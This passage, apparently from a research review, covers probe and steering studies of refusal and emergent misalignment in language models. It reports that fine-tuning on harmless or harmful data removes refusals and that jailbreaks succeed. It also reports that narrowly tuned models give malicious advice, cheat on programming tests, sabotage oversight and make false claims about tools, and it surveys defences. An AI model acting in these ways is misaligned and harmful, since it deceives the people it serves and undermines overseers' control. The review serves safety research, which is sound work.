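The choice of prompts to contrast can also change the direction substantially, even within a single model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues compared directions based on refusals of harmful requests with directions based on refusals of harmless ones, using harmless requests that the model had answered as the reference for both. The average cosine was about 0.10, lower than the 0.155 Reblitz-Richardson found between the base and instruct models. The difference in means mostly reflects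 the content of the harmful requests when a base model answers many of them, but it also reflects the decision to refuse when an instruct model refuses nearly all of them. A cosine of 0.155 is therefore weak evidence on its own that post-training created a new mechanism.

These explanations make the findings compatible, but they do not show that Olmo 3 works like Gemma or Qwen. A more direct test is whether the value along the instruct model's refusal direction predicts which harmful requests the Olmo 3 base model refuses. If it does not, the case for a newly built mechanism would be much stronger.

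### Answers that tuned models decline to give

Refusal training might also change how a model represents the information it declines to share. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested this with Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters and with Yi-6B. They asked the models for numerical attributes of 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. The attributes included a country's average IQ, the divorce rate in an occupation and a politician's height. Many of the questions have no reliable answer, and the researchers were interested only in what the models would say.

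The instruct models refused 63% of the questions on average, but the rate varied greatly by model and topic. Gemma 2 9B refused every question about substance abuse in an occupation and none about yearly income, while the 2B model refused all the income questions. Shrivastava and Holtzman used prompts designed to get past the refusals and recorded the number in each answer.

They then gave the model a neutral sentence that only named the country, occupation or person, and stored the activation at its last token. A linear regression predicted the recorded answer from this activation:

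*ŵ* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + *λI*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*y*

Each row of *A* is one activation, *y* holds the answers, and *λ* penalises large weights. The researchers scored the probes by Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predictions and answers lie on a rising straight line, and reported the best layer.

In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation was around 0.7 for most attributes and sometimes above 0.9. Correlations were lower in the smaller models, though many of their probes still reached about 0.6. For a country's average IQ, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in all three models.

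To test transfer from base to instruct models, Shrivastava and Holtzman fitted probes to predict each base model's answers from its activations. They then applied these probes unchanged to the instruct model's activations and compared the predictions with the instruct model's answers. For countries and many occupations, the base probes did about as well as probes fitted on the instruct model. They often did much worse for political leaders and invented people, although probes fitted on the instruct model were also weak in many of those cases.

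The failure to transfer for invented people is unsurprising, since neither model has learned facts about them and each may make up a different number. For countries, both models can draw on the same pre-training data. Successful transfer there suggests that tuning preserved the relevant information, but it does not show that each attribute has its own direction. A model's answers about average IQ, life expectancy and infant mortality may all follow a country's wealth, so a probe that detects wealth could predict all three. Testing the probe among countries with similar incomes would help show whether it relies on wealth.

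Pearson correlation also ignores shifts and changes of scale. If the base probe predicts 80, 90 and 100 and the instruct model outputs 90, 100 and 110, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is 10 too low. The correlation therefore measures how well the probe predicts the order and relative spacing of the model's outputs, not their actual values.

Shrivastava and Holtzman assumed that base models do not refuse, which conflicts with Kissane and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 9B. The assumption probably had little effect on their study, because the questions were unfinished sentences that ended just before a number, which a base model would normally complete.

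The elicited answers also depended partly on the prompts. Probes that read activations from the eliciting prompt usually predicted the answers better than probes that read the neutral sentence. With one of the two kinds of prompt, the correlation rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case. Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that the models may have generated some answers in response to the prompt instead of drawing on something they already represented.

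### Does the tuned model use this information?

Shrivastava and Holtzman state in their abstract that instruct models "actively" use the decoded information. To support this, they asked the models to compare pairs, such as which of two countries had more income inequality. They sampled 15,000 pairs for each attribute, so each occupation appeared in about 32 comparisons. They again had to get past refusals. They left out the invented people because the method did not work for them.

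A Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into a score *s* for each item. It assumes that

*P*(model chooses A over B) = exp(*s*ₐ) / (exp(*s*ₐ) + exp(*s*ᵦ))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring item's chance to 73%. In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between these scores and the probe's predictions exceeded 0.7 for the average IQ of an occupation and for the percentage of women in it.

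These results show that the model answers two forms of the same question consistently, but not that it uses the probe's direction to make the comparison. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained the probe to predict the model's direct answers, so its predictions should correlate with any other answers that depend on the same knowledge, whichever activations the model uses. They also reported the highest correlation over all layers, which makes a positive result more likely.

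The percentage of women is also a poor example of refused information, because Gemma 2 9B declined only 10% of those questions. The comparisons used probes fitted on the instruct model rather than the transferred probes, so they do not test whether the instruct model uses a direction inherited from its base model.

The paper's discussion is more cautious than its abstract and describes the evidence as preliminary. The experiments did not test its most worrying scenario, in which a model might give someone worse career advice because of a hidden assumption about people in their occupation. Researchers could test this by replacing one occupation's value along the base probe's direction with another's, then checking whether the instruct model's comparisons and career advice change as predicted.

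## Fine-tuning aligned models on harmless data

Developers often train a finished chat model further on their own data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can weaken refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful, as with the ordinary instruction sets Alpaca and Dolly. They suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may work against it.

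Probes can test one version of the first explanation, that the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. If that is right, a probe fitted on the original model should no longer separate the two in the versions that refuse less. If the probe still works, the problem is probably in the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, which Weng and colleagues also suspect is the fragile part.

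An older study of preference training gave some reason to expect the second result. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a small model, GPT-2 medium, to write less toxic text. The output of each MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors *v*:

MLP(*x*) = Σ *σ*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

The weight of each vector depends on how well the activation *x* matches a second vector, *k*ᵢ, and the function *σ* keeps the weight near zero for poor matches. Some of the vectors make insults and swear words more likely. Training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed these vectors. Instead, many small changes in earlier layers shifted the activations so that they triggered the toxic vectors less. Making seven of the vectors easier to trigger raised the score to 0.458, so the training had bypassed the model's ability to write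 toxic text without removing it.

### Which data weakened refusal

Cao and colleagues tested whether something similar happens to refusal in eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on five harmless data sets, using three random seeds per data set, which gave 120 versions. They made another 18 by training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on three of the data sets.

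Each version answered 288 harmful requests, and a judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, a deflection, compliance or incoherent text. Cao and colleagues count fine-tuning as having "weakened refusal" if it raised the share of compliant answers by at least 10 percentage points, which it did in 84 of the 138 versions. A second judge model agreed with the first on 98.1% of answers, but on only 93.3% of those from the models trained in full.

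The table covers LoRA training of seven of the eight models, with 21 versions per data set. It omits the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

| Data set | Content | Versions with weakened refusal | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
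| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3 of 21 | About 0 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | About 0 |

Training all the weights had a larger effect. All 18 versions trained this way had weakened refusal and complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

Instruction-style data therefore caused most of the damage, but the type of data does not fully predict the result. All three GSM8K cases came from OLMo-2-13B, where harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Results also varied with the random seed, by as much as 26 points for the same model and data set.

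The comparison does not show which feature of instruction data is responsible. Alpaca and Dolly contain many kinds of open-ended requests, each followed by a helpful answer, so the model may learn to comply with anything phrased as an instruction. Mathematics problems resemble harmful requests much less. *DataShield* (2026) supports part of this explanation. It finds that harmless fine-tuning raises a model's overall compliance and proposes filtering out the examples that contribute most.

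Filtering the fine-tuning data may only reduce the problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. When they chose the examples at random, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 6% to about 76%. When they chose the examples whose training updates conflicted least with safety, according to one of two measures, the share still rose to 53%.

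### The request's last token and the template's last token

Cao and colleagues fitted probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the request's last token, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before. Retention, the tuned model's separation divided by the original's, ranged from 0.97 to 1.13, and AUROC never fell below 0.9987. These results included a Ministral-8B version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning did move the activations. Where refusal had weakened, they typically moved by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless means, but this hardly affected the separation along the probe's direction.

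At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in the versions whose refusal had weakened and 0.87 in those whose refusal had held. The scores of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless requests, which had not changed. In the versions with weakened refusal, the gap between the two mean scores shrank to 0.53 of its original size, and the spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives 0.41, close to the median retention of 0.38, so these two changes account for nearly all of the loss.

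The probe still ranked the requests well at this token, with an AUROC of at least 0.981, but its original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token.

Cao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the most effective tools for scraping email addresses, before and after training it on Alpaca. On a scale where 0 is the original model's mean for harmless requests and 1 is its mean for harmful ones, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.90 at the request's last token. At the template's last token it fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the tuned model listed the tools. A low score does not guarantee compliance. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined, giving a warning instead of its stock refusal.

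The same pattern held across requests. In most models, a fine-tuned version's scores at the template's last token separated the harmful requests it answered from those it refused, with median AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.96. The original model's scores for the same requests gave only 0.45 to 0.68, so the requests that the fine-tuned versions answered were not mainly ones that the original model had already scored as borderline.

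### Other probes and other requests

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement with several other probes and sets of requests. The table gives median retention.

| Probe or test set | Request's last token: weakened | Request's last token: held | Template's last token: weakened | Template's last token: held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refit linear probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
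| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Frozen linear probe, XSTest prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Frozen linear probe, unseen sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

**A change in direction explains only part of the lost separation.** At the template's last token, the refit and nonlinear probes kept more of the separation than the frozen linear probe, but even the refit probe lost a third of it.

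**Fine-tuning disturbs the template's last token in general.** Every training example teaches the model how to begin an answer, so some drop in probe retention at this token might be unrelated to harm. To measure this, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe for whether a request was longer than the median for its class. Its retention fell to 0.72 where refusal had held and 0.58 where refusal had weakened. The harmfulness probe's retention was higher than the length probe's where refusal had held and much lower where it had weakened, so general disturbance cannot explain the whole pattern.

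**The source of the requests matters more than their length.** The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probe could still separate them at the last token after fine-tuning even if the model no longer represented harm. Cao and colleagues got the same results on 202 pairs matched for word count, which rules out length as the explanation but doesn't rule out source.

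They also tested the probes on requests from datasets the probes weren't trained on. Even in the original models, AUROC was only 0.83 to 0.96 for separating harmful requests from ordinary ones, and 0.67 to 0.93 for separating them from harmless requests that look harmful. At the request's last token, retention was 0.84 in models whose refusal had weakened and 0.94 in models whose refusal had held. This loss is small compared with the fall to 0.46 at the template's last token, but it qualifies the finding that the harmfulness signal is intact, because the models that refused less had also lost slightly more of the signal.

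The two positions also seem to contain different information. With the original thresholds, the probe at the template's last token flagged 97% to 99% of harmful requests from new sources, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests that look harmful, which chat models tend to refuse. The probe at the request's last token flagged 27% to 51% of the harmful requests and 1% to 6% of the harmless ones. The template probe therefore resembles a measure of how inclined the model is to refuse, as Zhao and colleagues would predict. Its training labels could not prevent this because seven of the eight original models complied with fewer than 8% of the harmful requests, which made "harmful" and "refused" nearly the same label.

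This makes the two main findings less surprising. A probe that partly measures refusal should lose separation when the model refuses less often, but there is no obvious reason to expect the same of a probe that measures the content of a request.

### Frozen probes after harmful fine-tuning

Training on harmful examples is a harder test because it directly teaches the model to answer requests it used to refuse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested six chat models after this training had almost eliminated their refusals. They read activations only at the template's last token, so their results don't cover the request's last token.

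Their requests control for source better than Cao and colleagues' main set does, because the harmful and harmless ones came from the same collection. A classifier that used only words reached an AUROC of about 0.84 on them, compared with 0.992 for AdvBench against Alpaca. After the harmful training, the frozen probes scored between 0.750 and 0.995 and beat the word classifier in 67 of 72 tests. With the original thresholds, however, accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of the tests, compared with 50% for guessing, and in several models the probe classed nearly every request as harmless.

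Jungseob Lee and colleagues fitted these probes on the same 400 requests they used for testing, which tends to raise the scores. When they repeated the test on new requests for Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942 across layers, against 0.813 for the word classifier. The ranking therefore held on the new requests too, but at some layers it was hardly better than one based on words alone. Setting a new threshold with harmless requests raised the average of the detection rate and the pass rate from 60% to 71%.

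They also compared three of the chat models with their base models, giving both the same tokens, including the chat template. New probes scored 0.907 to 0.944 on the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 on the chat models. Each chat model scored higher than its base model at every layer tested, by 0.026 to 0.043. Weng and colleagues found no systematic gain from post-training, but they used different formats and positions for the two kinds of model. With the inputs matched, post-training seems to make harmfulness slightly easier for probes to detect just before the answer. Most of the separation already exists in the base model, which may be why fine-tuning a chat model does not easily remove it.

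### The "broken routing" account

Guo and colleagues propose that models lose refusals after harmless fine-tuning because, although they still represent harmful content, fine-tuning disrupts a narrow route through the last layers that turns this representation into a refusal.

They first looked at which words scored highest at each layer at the start of the answer. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that the representations of harmful requests drift without merging with those of harmless ones.

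Their second piece of evidence concerns the weights. For each part of the network, they measured how sensitive the probability of a scripted refusal was to small changes in the weights. They used the largest eigenvalue of the matrix

*F* = (1/*N*) Σ *g* *g*ᵀ

where *g* is the gradient of the refusal's log-probability on one request. After fine-tuning, this sensitivity rose by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's MLP, compared with only 1.2 for correct answers to science questions.

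Weaker refusal could have caused the increase instead of resulting from it. At the output, the gradient for a refusal word with probability *p* is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it grows as the word becomes less likely. If *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.5, this factor rises 50-fold, and its square, which enters *F*, rises 2,500-fold. Any training that made refusals less likely could therefore raise the measure. This does not explain why sensitivity kept falling in the middle layers, so the location of the change may still be informative.

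Guo and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning damages safety much more than general ability. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B support this, since unsafe answers rose from 7% to 64% while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 74% to 70%. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, MMLU accuracy fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Some of that model's lost refusals may therefore be due to a general loss of ability.

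Refusals were also easy to restore. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to 0%, and *Safety at One Shot* reports that a single example can be enough. This suggests that the model does not need to relearn which requests are harmful. The evidence would be stronger with refusal rates for harmless requests, because a model that had learned to refuse everything would also give no unsafe answers. Guo and colleagues report only general ability after the recovery.

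In another test, making one model begin its answers with an apology cut unsafe answers from 60% to 2% without changing any weights. A refusal naturally follows an apology whatever the user asked, so this result is weak evidence that the model recognises harm.

### Does the shift cause the weaker refusals?

Across their 138 versions, Cao and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of −0.87 between the rise in harmful compliance and retention at the template's last token. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so −1 would mean that every version with a larger rise had lower retention. Within single models, the correlation ranged from −0.93 to −0.69. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the relationship is causal.

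Part of this correlation comes from the versions of each model falling into two distinct groups. If nine versions of a model have weakened refusal and low retention, and six have neither, the expected correlation is −0.72 even when the two measures are unrelated within each group. The correlations for Qwen3-8B (−0.72) and Qwen3-32B (−0.69) are no stronger than that. The other six models show a more graded relationship.

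Retention fell before most of the rise in harmful compliance, which fits a causal explanation but doesn't establish one. In the LoRA versions that ended with weakened refusal, median retention had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final value of 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 points of its eventual 22. But a continuous score can move before behaviour does even if both reflect some other change. For example, if a model refuses whenever some internal value exceeds 5, that value can fall from 10 to 6 without changing the answers.

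The effect of a given loss of separation also varies by model. Five versions of Gemma-3-12B retained only 0.42 to 0.50 of their original separation, yet their harmful compliance rose by at most 8 points. The versions of Qwen3-32B whose compliance rose by 11 to 20 points retained 0.57 to 0.76.

Guo and colleagues tested causation by replacing activations in the tuned model with those from the model before harmless fine-tuning. They measured *m*, the score of the strongest refusal word minus that of the strongest compliance word, at the first token of the answer:

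effect = (*m* after replacement − *m* in the tuned model) / (*m* in the earlier model − *m* in the tuned model)

Replacing the activation after the final layer had an effect of 0.969, and the paper concludes that the final layer is the main cause of the change. This inference is weak because only the final normalisation and the output weights come after that layer. Replacing its output therefore almost guarantees that the first word will match the earlier model's, wherever the damage occurred.

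Jungseob Lee and colleagues ran a more informative test, although it follows harmful fine-tuning. They replaced one layer's activations with the original model's at every token of the prompt and answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this at layer 15 of 32 brought the refusal rate back to 77–91%, compared with 92–96% in the original model. Using activations from an unrelated harmless prompt had almost no effect. The later layers could therefore still produce refusals when given the original activations, even though training had changed those layers too.

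This need not contradict the smaller effects that Guo and colleagues found at earlier layers. They replaced the activation of only one token, so attention in later layers could still copy altered information from the rest of the prompt.

When Jungseob Lee and colleagues restored only the refusal direction in Llama, they recovered few refusals. A one-dimensional summary of the full replacement also recovered little in Llama and Yi-1.5-9B, but it could match the full replacement in OLMo-2-13B. The shift along a single direction may therefore explain most of the damage in some models and only a small part in others. These tests used four training runs, and the results could differ after harmless fine-tuning.

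Another approach is to prevent the shift during training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) finds that a model's refusal direction drifts during instruction tuning, and penalizes changes in the activations' projections onto the original direction. If this preserves refusals, as intended, the drift probably contributes to their loss. The evidence would be much stronger if an equally large penalty on an unrelated direction preserved fewer refusals, because any such penalty also limits how far training can change the model.

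## Fine-tuning that creates or targets a behaviour direction

Fine-tuning on harmless data mainly makes a chat model refuse less, but fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful data can also make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model never did. For the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

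This effect differs from losing refusals. Models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned either when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the answers matters more than their content. They also found the effect in a base model, so it does not depend on fine-tuning undoing safety training. However, that model answered everything with code, which made misaligned answers hard to tell apart from insecure code.

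Fine-tuning on bad advice can cause emergent misalignment, as fine-tuning on bad code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight domains, including health and personal finance. When the model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

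The effect is less consistent in open models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12. The measured rates are also uncertain, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they change substantially when a different judge model scores the same answers.

### Convergent directions

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for an internal cause of misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. As Miles Wang and colleagues describe the method, the direction *v* is the difference between the model's mean activations on its own misaligned and aligned answers. Because both sets of answers come from the same misaligned model, *v* cannot simply mark whether a model was fine-tuned, which was the problem with Zolfaghari's probes. It may still reflect differences in topic or style.

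Adding *v* to the original model's activations made it misaligned. Removing *v* from several other misaligned models made them more aligned, so a direction from one fine-tuned model can work in others. Directions from models trained on different data sets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment. Some of their models used rank-1 LoRA adapters, each of which can add only multiples of one fixed vector. Different adapters seemed to specialise in different kinds of misalignment.

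Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the directions were similar because the training sets had the same form, a user asking for advice and an assistant giving it. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for the medical direction and the one from insecure code.

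They then rewrote the bad medical advice as programming tasks without changing its content. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the misalignment direction from the rewritten data had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the original direction. Rewriting advice as programming tasks, or code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half across the models and data sets they tested. The directions therefore converge when the training sets are similar, but these models do not all share a single misalignment direction.

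### What remains after removal

If one direction fully explained emergent misalignment, removing it would return the model to normal. The table includes two tests of this by Li and colleagues. It also includes one by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), reported in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they identified the five attention heads that moved activations most towards the misalignment direction, and replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's.

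| Model and training data | Intervention | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, medical | Remove the model's own direction | 4.48% | 1.30% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, medical | Remove the insecure-code direction | 4.48% | 15.28% |
| 32B model, all weights trained | Remove a persona direction | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, medical | Replace five heads | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, financial | Replace five heads | 50.7% | 12.5% |
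| Qwen2.5-3B, sports | Replace five heads | 41.7% | 11.1% |

Even in the successful tests, between a quarter and three fifths of the misalignment remained. This remaining misalignment may depend on other directions, or on layers that the intervention did not reach.

The increase to 15.28% may have occurred because removing a direction sets the activation's value along it to zero. If that value is normally −3 in the medical model, removal moves the activation 3 units towards the misaligned side. Li and colleagues' comparison did not include a random direction, so general disruption could also explain the increase.

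Three of the five heads were the same in all three of Haseeb and Tahir's models. They computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical model, which weakens this overlap as evidence. The drop in misalignment is better evidence because replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect, though they measured it on only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

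### Whether fine-tuning creates the direction

Results from Miles Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly strengthens features that already exist. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text, then checked which of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features became more active after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Several of the other influential features related to sarcasm.

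Their explanation is that any change that makes bad advice more likely helps the model fit the training data. Strengthening a malicious character is one such change, but it also makes the character's other behaviours more likely.

Li and colleagues object that the tuned models do not behave as if they had switched to an evil character. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the tuned models' answers were less evil when the prompt's activations in the original model were further from those of the training prompts, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent trend. The correlation is probably inflated, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the correlation for the best layer. The two accounts are compatible if fine-tuning strengthens the persona features mainly on prompts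 that resemble the training data.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Narrow training also changes activations on text that has nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six were emergently misaligned, six had learned a word-guessing game and one had learned to love cats. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

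*δ*ⱼ = mean of (fine-tuned activation − original activation) at token *j*

To interpret *δ*, they inserted it into a short prompt and looked at which words the model then predicted. Between 20% and 80% of the 20 most likely words were relevant to the training data. They also added *δ* to the activations while the model answered ordinary prompts. The model trained on risky financial advice then wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

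An AI agent that saw these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results identified it in only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The task was harder for the emergently misaligned models, where the traces alone revealed harmful training data or odd behaviour in three of six cases.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its errors by making baking-related text more likely whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's value along *δ* with the original model's value. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of ordinary web text improved in two.

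Mixing in unrelated text clearly weakened the trace, even at one web text for every ten training documents, although one of the three models then learned the false facts less well. More varied data may also reduce misbehaviour. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of six models trained on bad advice became significantly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%. Experiments that use only narrow data may therefore exaggerate both the trace and the misbehaviour.

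Minder and colleagues found minimal or no traces after broad fine-tuning in the style of chat training. Models adapted to a somewhat wider domain had weaker traces that were still partly detectable. Narrowly tuned models are therefore poor stand-ins for instruct models. Averaging over random text picks out changes that are present on nearly every input, whereas a refusal mechanism should become active mainly on harmful requests. This method could therefore easily miss the large changes in refusal directions that Du and colleagues found after post-training.

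### Concept ablation fine-tuning

If training strengthens an unwanted direction, developers can try to prevent training from using it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced one method for this, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), in 2025. Researchers first find directions in the model's activations and decide which ones represent unwanted concepts. During training, they remove these directions from every activation at the chosen layers. Changes along the removed directions then no longer affect the output, so training has to fit the data in some other way. After training, they run the model without removing the directions.

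According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B compared with ordinary fine-tuning. It also gave a better trade-off between misalignment and performance on the training task. The main drawback is the preparation, since each model needs its own sparse autoencoder and people to interpret the features. CAFT was less effective against the traces that Minder and colleagues studied, where a substantial bias remained.

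Preventive steering adds the unwanted persona vector during training. Suppose that fitting the bad data requires a value of 4 along the vector. If developers add 4 during training, the weights do not need to supply any of it, and the trait is absent once the steering stops. If they subtract 4 instead, the weights must supply 8, all of which remains when the steering stops. This may explain another result from Drake and Eberstadt, in which steering a model away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. That result comes from a single training run.

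*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared preventive steering with other defences. Preventive steering was very effective at preventing emergent misalignment in supervised training and kept answers coherent, but in reinforcement learning it could stop a model from learning its task. The best method overall mixed in safe examples that an aligned model predicted much better than misaligned models did, and it did not act on directions.

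### HARC

HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) strengthens two directions, unlike CAFT, which keeps training away from a direction. Some jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness signal before the answer begins, but *HARC* reports that the signal can return while the model is writing the harmful answer, too late to prevent it. The training therefore acts on the prompt and the first 32 tokens of the answer.

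For the prompt, *p*ₕ is the cosine between the activation at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction, and *p*ᵣ is the cosine between the activation at the template's last token and the refusal direction. With a target value *m*, the losses are

harmful prompt: max(0, *m* − *p*ₕ) + max(0, *m* − *p*ᵣ)

harmless prompt: max(0, *p*ₕ) + max(0, *p*ᵣ)

If *m* is 0.5 and a harmful prompt has cosines of 0.6 and 0.1, only the second falls short, and the loss is 0.4. Similar losses apply to the answer. Another term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and a final one penalises changes to its output on harmless requests. The method trains LoRA weights and recomputes the directions every 200 steps.

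The closest comparison is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Ordinary tuning | HARC | Qwen-2.5-7B: original | Ordinary tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success, average of four | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Success of jailbreak disguised as code | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |
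| Average capability score | 66.8 | 64.7 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 63.0 | 71.7 |

HARC made the models safer than ordinary tuning did and made them refuse fewer harmless prompts. It did little harm to other abilities. Scores for following detailed instructions fell by about one point in Llama and three in Qwen, while average scores rose slightly.

These results are good evidence that the whole method works, but they do not isolate the effect of the two directions. Ordinary tuning also lacked the penalty on changes to harmless answers, which could explain much of its higher rate of mistaken refusals. The losses also do not directly make refusal depend on harmfulness, because each cosine has its own term. One could test for this dependence directly by adding the harmfulness direction before and after training and checking whether it produces refusals more reliably afterwards.

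### Behaviours that the training did not target

HARC helped least with the jailbreak that disguises requests as code. The model's activations on these prompts were nearly perpendicular to both directions, which left HARC little signal to strengthen. Further training on about 160 harmful examples also broke the protection, so someone who can change the weights can easily undo it.

Tests for emergent misalignment have similar gaps. Miles Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it became more likely to sabotage oversight and to claim results from tools it could not use. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model than in a comparison model, so a known direction gave some warning. However, adding that feature to the original model did not increase false claims about tools, while adding a deception-related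 feature did. Removing only the toxic persona feature might therefore have left these false claims in place.

Whether fine-tuning appears to remove misalignment can also depend on how researchers test the model. Miles Wang and colleagues almost eliminated a model's misalignment by training it on 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reported similarly quick recoveries but attributed them largely to differences in response length. When the lengths matched, further training could make the recovered models misaligned again.

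*Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common remedies for misalignment can hide it, so that the model misbehaves only when the prompt contains certain cues. It cites a small experiment by Bejjani (2026) on inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts tell the model to misbehave so that it learns not to misbehave without the instruction. The instructions that best prevented misalignment in normal use also triggered it most strongly when they appeared in later prompts.

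Methods that act on directions also need someone to choose the directions. Miles Wang and colleagues could find the main persona features among the 100 features most active on the training data, without using any misalignment tests. But to learn which features affected behaviour, they had to steer the model and measure a kind of misbehaviour they already knew about.

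## Activation probes as monitors

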